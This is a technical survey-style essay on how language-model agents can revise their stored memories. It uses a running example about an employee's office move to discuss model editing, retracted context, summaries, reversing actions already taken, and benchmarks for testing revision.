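AGM theory and truth maintenance both treat the stored beliefs as everything the reasoner believes. When a JTMS labels a belief C OUT, the program it serves stops using C, because the program has no other copy. If a language-model agent's memory store retracts C, the model's weights may still imply it, the text of the current session may still state it, and an old summary may repeat it. The agent may also have already acted on C.

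### What the model learned in training

Suppose the store holds A and B but not D, and the office manager writes that the closure notice for 13 June was a mistake. The agent retracts B, and C goes OUT. But if the model's weights encode that 13 June is a public holiday in Lisbon, the model can conclude C again from A. The agent has contracted its store by C, but the store and the weights together still imply C.

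A model usually follows a record that openly contradicts its training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, with a one-sentence false answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had first given their own answer. After answering first, models were also less likely to adopt false answers about well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the best known. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect than either factor, cutting the rate from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

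A designer should therefore put the records in the context window before the question, tell the model that the records take precedence, and avoid asking it for a first guess. This works only if the store contains a relevant record. Retracting B leaves no text that contradicts the holiday, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. The writer should also store the manager's report that the Lisbon office is open on 13 June.

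*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) describes a way to find such conflicts in advance. The system asks the model about each new fact without giving it any records. If the model declines to answer, the fact is new. If it answers wrongly, its trained-in knowledge is out of date, and the store needs an explicit correction. If it answers correctly, the system doesn't store the fact. This saves space, but C could then rest on a holiday that has no node in the store, so the agent couldn't trace or withdraw it. The system also trains selected memories into the weights, where relabelling can't change them.

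### Why editing a fact leaves its consequences in place

Model editing changes the weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular prompt. If a developer had trained A into the model, an edit could make it answer "Porto" when someone asks where Ana works. Tests on two benchmarks, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), showed that the model's answers about the consequences of an edit often don't change too. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) later reported that after edits with ROME, a well-known method, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly, but only 12.5% of questions that needed a further step of reasoning.

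*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) explains how a fine-tuned model can state a new fact but still reason from the old one. To answer "Is Ana's office closed on 13 June?", a model must first identify her office and then recall when it closes. The second step starts using the result of the first in the model's middle layers. If Ana's office has changed from Lisbon to Porto, fine-tuning on the new fact mainly changes processing near the output and leaves the middle layers representing Lisbon. The model can then answer "Porto" when asked directly, but still use Lisbon to work out the closure.

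Shi tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, they recalled the edited facts 97% to 100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of two-step questions that depended on them. With their original facts, they had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the same kind of question. Shi then replaced the middle-layer state with the one the unedited model has when it reads the new entity's name. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second step still worked. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar timing problem with ROME, where later layers lacked the intermediate result they needed.

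A training method that targets the middle-layer state raised Shi's two-step accuracy to between 62% and 71%, but it also damaged answers about other subjects, such as other people's citizenship when the edit changed one person's. Of the questions about other subjects that the models had answered correctly before, they still got only 46% to 66% right, and only 26% to 42% after plain fine-tuning. An edit that moved Ana to Porto might therefore also change the model's answers about where some of her colleagues work. The models had to answer all these questions without written reasoning, and a model that first wrote down "Ana works in Porto" would probably do better.

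Even a perfect version of this method would correct only the conclusions that the model works out when asked. If the developer had also trained the model on the sentence "Ana is off work on 13 June", C would be a separate fact in the weights, with no justification for the system to follow.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing lacks much of what rational belief revision needs. An edit request normally gives a prompt and a new answer, but not the source or strength of the evidence. The right response also depends on the model's background beliefs, which nobody has checked. Some new information doesn't determine a new answer. "Ana no longer works in Lisbon" leaves open where she works now, so replacing one output with another expresses it poorly. They also doubt that models have learned a procedure for revising beliefs that a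 few steps of fine-tuning could trigger, because training on fixed text never required one.

Their standard is a Bayesian reasoner, which recalculates every belief that depends on the changed one. If Ana's leave is left aside, the calculation for C is

P(off) = P(off | Lisbon) P(Lisbon) + P(off | Porto) P(Porto).

Suppose the probability that she is off is 0.95 if she works in Lisbon and 0.05 if she works in Porto. If the probability of Lisbon falls from 0.9 to 0.05, the probability that she is off should fall from 0.86 to about 0.10.

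Hase and colleagues compared a small model with this standard by training it on an artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of study affected their likely occupation. After an edit, the model gave the new fact correctly 100% of the time. When the edit should also have changed a second answer, the model got that answer right 1% of the time. A larger model might do better than this one, which had 83 million parameters, but Shi's results show that the gap persists in models about a hundred times that size. Facts about Ana should stay in the store, where the agent can trace what depends on them.

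### Retracted text in the current session

Suppose the agent retrieves A at the start of a session and writes, "Ana works in Lisbon, so she is off on 13 June." An hour later, Ana mentions that she has moved to Porto. The store can retract A immediately, but the retrieved record and the agent's sentence are still in the context window, and the model reads both on every later call. It has to disregard this withdrawn text, as the models that Park and colleagues tested had to.

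Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured how strongly a statement still affects a model after it has been corrected. Each of 200 short passages contained a statement and its correction, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." For this example, Ding compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Thursday" and "Monday" as the next word after "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control version, Thursday was the day of a dinner, so the model had seen the word but not as the day of the meeting.

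In eight of nine open-weight models, the corrected statement raised the odds of the old value relative to the new one by a factor of about 1.8 to 10. The new value may have started far ahead, so the models did not necessarily answer "Thursday" most of the time. But a correction has less effect than removing the old text.

This happens because the models compute an internal state for each word when they read it, and a later correction doesn't change that state. In three of the models, the answer drew directly on the old statement. In the other six, the old value reached the answer through the text after that statement, including the correction. Deleting the old statement but reusing the saved states of everything after it would therefore leave some of its influence.

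Old conclusions can cause errors in newer models too. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated memories, with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash as readers. When a source fact was corrected but an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, accuracy on later questions was 90.7%. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form gave 99.1%, so the errors came from the conclusion's content, not the extra text.

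After a retraction that affects the current task, the agent should start a fresh context, built from the records that are still valid and the parts of the conversation that don't depend on A. This means processing the text again, so it isn't worth doing for every small correction. If A had not been used in the session, a note of the change would probably be enough.

### Summaries that absorbed the belief

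Starting afresh from a summary of the session so far may carry the retracted belief along. For example, the summary might read, "Ana is free on 13 June. Next step: book the morning flight," without linking C to A.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied the summaries agents write when their context fills up. Of 29 summarization prompts used in agent systems, 21 ask for decisions or next steps as well as facts. In the summaries of one widely used system, up to 67.7% of the open tasks had no source in any tool output or earlier summary, compared with 3.4% of exact identifiers. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent was carrying out a specific summary entry when it failed. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested, but the summary recorded only "send the movie list", and the agent sent every title it had.

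In their remedy, a separate model checks each entry for a source and deletes those without one. This raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%. But it would not catch C, because the check accepts an earlier summary as a source. Once C has entered one summary, it counts as supported in the next. To handle retractions, the check should accept only sources that have not been retracted.

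Long-term summaries retain even more. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as a door code, in long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from the conversations. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word, so deleting the original message left most of them readable in the memories.

Their system, Linera, treats everything in the writer's context as a source of whatever it writes. Each memory's encryption key depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one key makes all the memories written from that source unreadable, wherever the copies are. No planted secret survived, but many sound memories disappeared as well. If a memory draws on *f* messages and the user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

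(1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>.

Summaries of whole sessions drew on an average of 181.5 messages each, directly or through older summaries, and deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73.0% of the summaries. When the writer worked from four messages at a time, the same deletion destroyed only 3.8%.

Rebuilding from the surviving messages reversed the drop in scores that the deletions had caused. For the session summaries, the score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 after the 1% deletion and returned to 27.9 after rebuilding. An agent can do the same after Ana's move. It should write small summaries, store the sources of each, and rewrite the affected summaries from their remaining sources, because editing the old ones could leave in sentences that came from A.

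Withdrawing a belief doesn't require deleting as much as removing a secret does. Chae and colleagues had a model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. At the greatest depth they tested, these records captured about half of the true dependencies, but following them still reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. The conclusions in their test followed simple yes-or-no rules, and links from free-text summaries are probably harder to record.

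The model can also reconstruct a withdrawn belief from records that never state it. Notes about Ana's tram route and her favourite lunch place near the office may still imply that she works in Lisbon. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 456 secrets in long conversations. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases.

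In AGM's terms, each secret had about 16 kernels among the remaining messages, and forgetting it meant deleting at least one message from each. Five deletions were always enough. But when a model chose ten messages to delete from twenty search results, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, largely because the search had missed some of the evidence. After Ana's move, the agent should also look for these indirect records and give them end dates. It can then test the result by asking a reader where Ana works now, without mentioning the move.

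### Actions already taken

In AGM theory, a revision is finished when the beliefs are consistent. But labelling C and E OUT doesn't cancel a ticket the agent has already bought. If the agent removes the purchase from its history, a later session will have no record of a ticket to cancel.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history and the world disagree. They stopped agents partway through tasks, saved the exact state of the simulated world, edited the history, and had another model continue.

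The first experiment used 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. The world kept the wrong value throughout. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from four versions of the history. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or incorrect entries that the model got right.

| History | Correct entries (%) |
|---|---|
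| Original, including the error | 50.1 |
| Original, with a neutral note | 50.6 |
| Original, with a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8 |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7 |

The models did worse with the rewritten history than with the unedited one, even though the rewritten history contained the right answer. The rewrite made it look as if the entry didn't need fixing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty, because the note came as a user's message and the rewrite appeared as the agent's own action. Much of the note's benefit also came from giving the correct value, since in a further test a note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect.

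In the second experiment, an agent changed a database as part of one of 65 kinds of everyday task. Pakhomov and colleagues then kept or reversed the change and, independently, made the receipt report success or failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the same two models then completed.

| State of the world | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28 | 45 |
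| Change present | 49 | 38 |

A true receipt helped in both cases, and a false one could lead to duplicate actions. In tasks where the change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs with a false failure receipt and 4% of runs with a true success receipt. The false receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the duplicates. The second test included six more models, and the effect of the receipt clearly depended on the state of the world in six of the eight models overall.

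The agent should therefore store the plan and the purchase separately. The plan, E, can go OUT with C, but "The agent bought a ticket for 13 June" should stay IN because it remains true whatever happens to the reasons for buying it. A dependency edge from C to the purchase should create a repair task when C fails, as the system of Li and colleagues lists actions to undo. The record should include the booking reference, how to cancel, and the refund deadline.

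Relabelling is easy to reverse, but cancelling a ticket may cost a fee. Even if C is still OUT after relabelling, it is only unsupported, so the agent should ask Ana before it cancels. It should close the repair task only after checking the booking with the airline, because its own record of the cancellation could be wrong. The agent can't undo some effects, such as a message telling Ana's colleagues that she will be away, but it can send a correction.

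A fresh context should include these open repairs. It doesn't need to repeat A, which might still influence the model. It could include the facts that Ana has a ticket for 13 June and that no current record shows she is off work that day, along with an instruction for the agent to ask her before the refund deadline.

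## Testing a memory that revises itself

After Ana's move, an agent has to withdraw some records, keep others, and answer questions about where she used to work. A single accuracy score can't show which of these the agent gets wrong, so a test needs several measures.

| Measure | What the tester counts | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct detection | Share of contradicted records that the system stops treating as current | Withdrawing A |
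| Affected recall | Share of records with no remaining support that the system withdraws | Withdrawing C and E when the store lacks D |
| Over-invalidation | Share of sound records that the system withdraws | Withdrawing C although D supports it |
| Under-invalidation | Share of records that should go but stay | Keeping C when nothing supports it |
| Historical accuracy | Correct answers about the past | "Where did Ana work in March?" |
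| Premise resistance | Answers that correct an outdated assumption in the question | "Since Ana works in Lisbon, which tram should she take on Monday?" |
| Cost | Tokens, time and outside checks | Messages asking Ana to confirm her leave |

Suppose a tester runs Ana's move twice. In the first run, the store holds A, B, C, D and E, and the system should drop only A. In the second, the store lacks D, and the system should drop A, C and E. Over the two runs, it should drop four records and keep five.

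| System | Rightly withdrawn | Wrongly kept | Wrongly withdrawn | Rightly kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces A and nothing else | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Withdraws everything linked to A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Follows links and checks for other support | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Withdraws every record | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first two systems each get seven of the nine records right. But the first would book a flight that there is no longer a reason to book, and the second would cancel one that Ana still wants.

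Published rates are hard to compare because papers define them differently. *PACMI* measures the share of cases with at least one error. In the StateGraph paper, Wang and colleagues count records, and their under-invalidation rate excludes records that the news contradicts directly. The system that replaces only A would have an under-invalidation rate of 50% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

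### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a message undermines an old record without mentioning it. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. An assistant planning the user's commute should infer from the second message that the cycling record may no longer be true.

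In half of the 400 scenarios, the old and new messages concern the same attribute, for example when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, they concern different attributes, as with the leg and the commute, which is closer to the relation between P and C. Models drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed and edited them. Each pair of messages appears in a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens.

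Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old record still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a new cycling route. The third asks for practical help, such as a commute plan, without mentioning either message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for scenarios with one attribute and then for those with two.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical help | Overall |
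|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
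| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised the change when asked directly, but when a question assumed the old state, it mostly answered as if that state still held. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The five memory systems in the lower rows all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o-mini on its own. Its task was easier in one respect, because Chao and colleagues shortened the history to fit its context window and always kept both relevant messages.

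Search errors explain only some of the failures. LightMem's search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, but even with that evidence in its context, the model failed 99% of the false-premise questions. The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the old record was among the three it compared with the new one, but it classified only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update.

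### How CUPMem revises its store

CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built in response, does most of its revising when writing to memory. It sorts records into ten domains, such as location, health and work, each with several slots. Some slots hold one current value, and others can hold several.

When a session contains new information, a model extracts the changes and predicts which other slots they might affect, as a new address could affect the user's commute. The system collects old records from the changed and predicted slots, plus a limited number from elsewhere. A model then decides whether to keep each record, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the slot as unknown. When answering, the reader may rely only on active records. It treats stale records as history, and an "unknown" mark stops it from falling back on the old value.

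After Ana's move, CUPMem could find C by predicting that a new office affects her schedule. But it stores no justifications, so the model would have to work out again whether D still supports C.

STALE contains no scenario in which the old record still holds, so a system that always answered "that may have changed" would pass all the direct questions. There is some reason to suspect CUPMem of excessive doubt, since it easily beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on false premises but did worse at practical help. It doesn't doubt everything, though. On StateChangeBench, which includes records that should stay, a reimplementation of CUPMem wrongly withdrew 10.6% of them and left 29.6% of the unsupported ones in place.

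Wang and colleagues' reimplementation of CUPMem scored 51.7% on STALE with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, while Chao and colleagues reported 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini. The grading may have differed slightly, but the drop is a reason for more independent tests. StateGraph scored 52.0% on STALE. On StateChangeBench, CUPMem used 90,600 tokens per case, about seven times as many as StateGraph.

### PACMI and the missing effect of propagation

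PACMI gives each record one of four states, listed here from least to most restricted.

| State | When PACMI assigns it | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Active | No change reaches the record | B |
| Needs verification | The record rests on one that has changed | C |
| Historical only | A plan or decision used such a record | E |
| Superseded | The news replaces the record | A |

In PACMI, a model compares new information with each old record and identifies the records it replaces. Code then follows the edges from those records, marking records reached by a "supports" edge as "needs verification" and those reached by a "used by" edge as "historical only". PACMI deletes no records. For a question about the present, its search adds 0.12 to the score of an active record and subtracts 0.22 from that of a superseded one. For a question about the past, it favours superseded and historical records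 instead. Another model call checks whether the question is based on outdated information and, if so, adds a correction to the prompt.

These rules would put E in a more restricted state than C, although nobody has yet checked whether C still holds. PACMI also doesn't look for other support, so having D in the store would make no difference.

The benchmark has 100 cases, each with six old records, one piece of news and three questions. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 100 for each kind of question.

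| Version | Present | False premise | Past | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| PACMI without propagation | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| PACMI without the premise check | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| PACMI without access to old values | 0 | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Linked notes in the style of A-Mem | 0 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| A model that rewrites records in place | 0 | 53 | 58 | 111 |

Keeping old values and checking premises clearly helped. Propagation, the part that comes from truth maintenance, made much less difference. The versions with and without it disagreed on 14 questions, and the version with propagation got 11 of them right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The paper notes that this doesn't show the two are equivalent. With twice as many questions and the same proportions, the figure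 would have been about 0.4%.

The small stores probably hid much of the effect. PACMI's search returned five items, and the news was among them for 98.7% of questions, so the answering model could usually work out the consequences itself. In a store of thousands of records, the search would often not return the news and the affected record together.

PACMI's record states can't show an advantage, although they look far more impressive, with an affected recall of 100% and no over-invalidation. Any other program with the same graph and rules would do equally well. In every case, the first record supports the second, a third uses the second, and the correct states for these three are "superseded", "needs verification" and "historical only", in that order. The other three records stay active. PACMI receives this graph as input, and its rules map the same edges to the same states, so once it has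 found the first record, it must get the other two right unless the code has a bug.

The over-invalidation figure is zero for a similar reason. No case contains a record that, like C when D supports it, is linked to the failed record but should survive. *PACMI* acknowledges both limits and does not claim superiority based on these figures.

### What general memory benchmarks measure

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long chat histories, including some about details the user later changed. A system that still gave Ana's old office after she announced her move would fail such a question. But according to *Beyond Recall* (2026), every correct answer in *LongMemEval* is a fact somebody stated in the conversation. The benchmark therefore can't test C, which the agent inferred. Its 30 false-premise questions concern things the user never mentioned, so a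 system can pass them by answering that it doesn't know. They don't test whether the system can resist a premise that used to be true.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, part of which tests "selective forgetting". A system reads a numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and is told that the newer fact is correct. Answering takes one fact for some questions and several for others.

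*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines what this part measures, using a program with no language model. The program keeps the latest value for each subject and relation, and answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly. For 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer depends on a statement that the list had replaced. In one, the list changes India's capital from New Delhi to Grosseto, but the official answer is still New Delhi. A system that follows the stated rule fails such questions, so a higher score on them can reflect a failure to discard replaced statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7% on the questions the program solved and 10.4% on those 67.

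The task also never requires a system to retract anything. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* reports that adding a model to handle changes to the store did not change the scores, because the test never triggered that model. Scores stayed at 100% for questions that needed one fact. For questions that needed several, they stayed at 28% on the shortest list and 17% on a longer one. Reading errors can also lower scores on questions that need several facts. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini at first extracted both necessary groups of facts for only 34 of 100 such questions.

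The rankings can also reverse between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that A-Mem beat StateGraph on MemoryAgentBench, by 43.1% to 36.6%, but lost to it on STALE, where A-Mem scored only 3.1%. A designer should use general benchmarks to check that a new memory still recalls ordinary facts, and test revision separately.

### How a good result can mislead

Some tests, such as PACMI's, supply the dependencies. This is a reasonable way to study propagation, but it leaves out finding the dependencies, the step that fails most often. StateGraph had to find them itself and missed more than a third.

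Researchers who test their own method also tend to write cases that suit it. They know which changes it can represent, and may leave out those it can't. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem's slots separately from STALE's topics, but both cover everyday matters such as health, location and commuting. Yiqi Wang is the first author of the PACMI, StateGraph and Tether papers, which share many other authors, so their three benchmarks don't independently confirm one another. Testing a method on somebody else's benchmark can reveal weaknesses. The method in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* scored five points below the alternative on MemoryAgentBench's multi-step questions until the researchers changed how it extracted facts.

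Using one model in several roles can hide its mistakes. In PACMI's tests, the same DeepSeek model wrote the final answers and graded them, so the grades may have been biased towards its own style or missed errors caused by its own misunderstandings. STALE used a separate grader for most systems and compared its grades with human grades on 240 answers. The two agreed on 95.8% of them, and the grader was more often too strict than too lenient.

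Compliance tests, such as Kumiho's 49 scenarios, can find bugs in an implementation but not errors in its specification. If the rules for PACMI ignore D, withdrawing C will pass a test based on those rules.

Finally, an agent can look safe because it hardly uses its memory. When Wang and colleagues ran FALLOUT with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published almost no failing objects with Mem0, but it checked every object. Mem0 had extracted no facts from 97% of the sessions, so the agent had almost no memory to rely on. Limiting the number of checks shows the difference a useful memory makes. In a smaller dataset, with one check allowed for every two objects, an agent without memory had to hold back 44% of the sound objects, while one with Tether held back 1 of 279.

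### A test plan

1. Ask people who don't know the method to write the cases, in matched groups. One group could include Ana's move with D in the store, her move without D, a move by another Ana, and an old staff list that arrives after the move. The writers should fix the correct state of every record before any system runs.

2. Give the system only the conversations. Put A, B and the news in separate sessions, and make the store much larger than the window. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that stale-memory benchmarks usually put the invalidating evidence in context already. Log what each search returns, so that missing evidence can be separated from bad reasoning.

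3. Run the system with its own edges, with the correct edges, and with propagation switched off. The difference between the first two shows the harm from missing or false edges. In the FALLOUT dataset where only some relations came in the same session as their verdicts, correct edges cut the share of objects with a failure upstream that the agent published with Tether from 9.1% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that harm therefore came from missing edges.

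4. Ask about the present and the past, and include questions with false premises and true ones. The true premises catch a system that doubts everything. Then give the agent a task, such as booking Ana's flight, and see what it does. *Many Steps into One* (2026) recommends editing facts and counting the stale answers, which would also be a simple way to adapt an existing recall benchmark.

5. Compare the system with simple alternatives that use the same model. These should include the latest-value rule, a global flush, no memory at all, and a strong current model that reads the whole history. If that model does as well at an acceptable price, the agent doesn't need the extra machinery.

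6. Vary how many checks the agent may make. Let it check freely, then allow half a check per record, then none. Report the errors and costs for each setting, and weight the errors by what the agent does with the belief. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the same memory may need a check before one action and not before another. Record which memories the agent checks as well, because earlier work described in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* found that agents concentrate their checks on memories that support the plan they already have.

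7. Use code to score the record states and actions. For free-text answers, use a grader from a different model family and have people regrade a sample. Repeat the runs, because hosted models don't always give the same answer twice. When Chao and colleagues ran two models five times on the same 20 scenarios of each type, the overall scores had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Treat each case, not each question, as one independent observation, since a single missing edge can spoil every answer about Ana.
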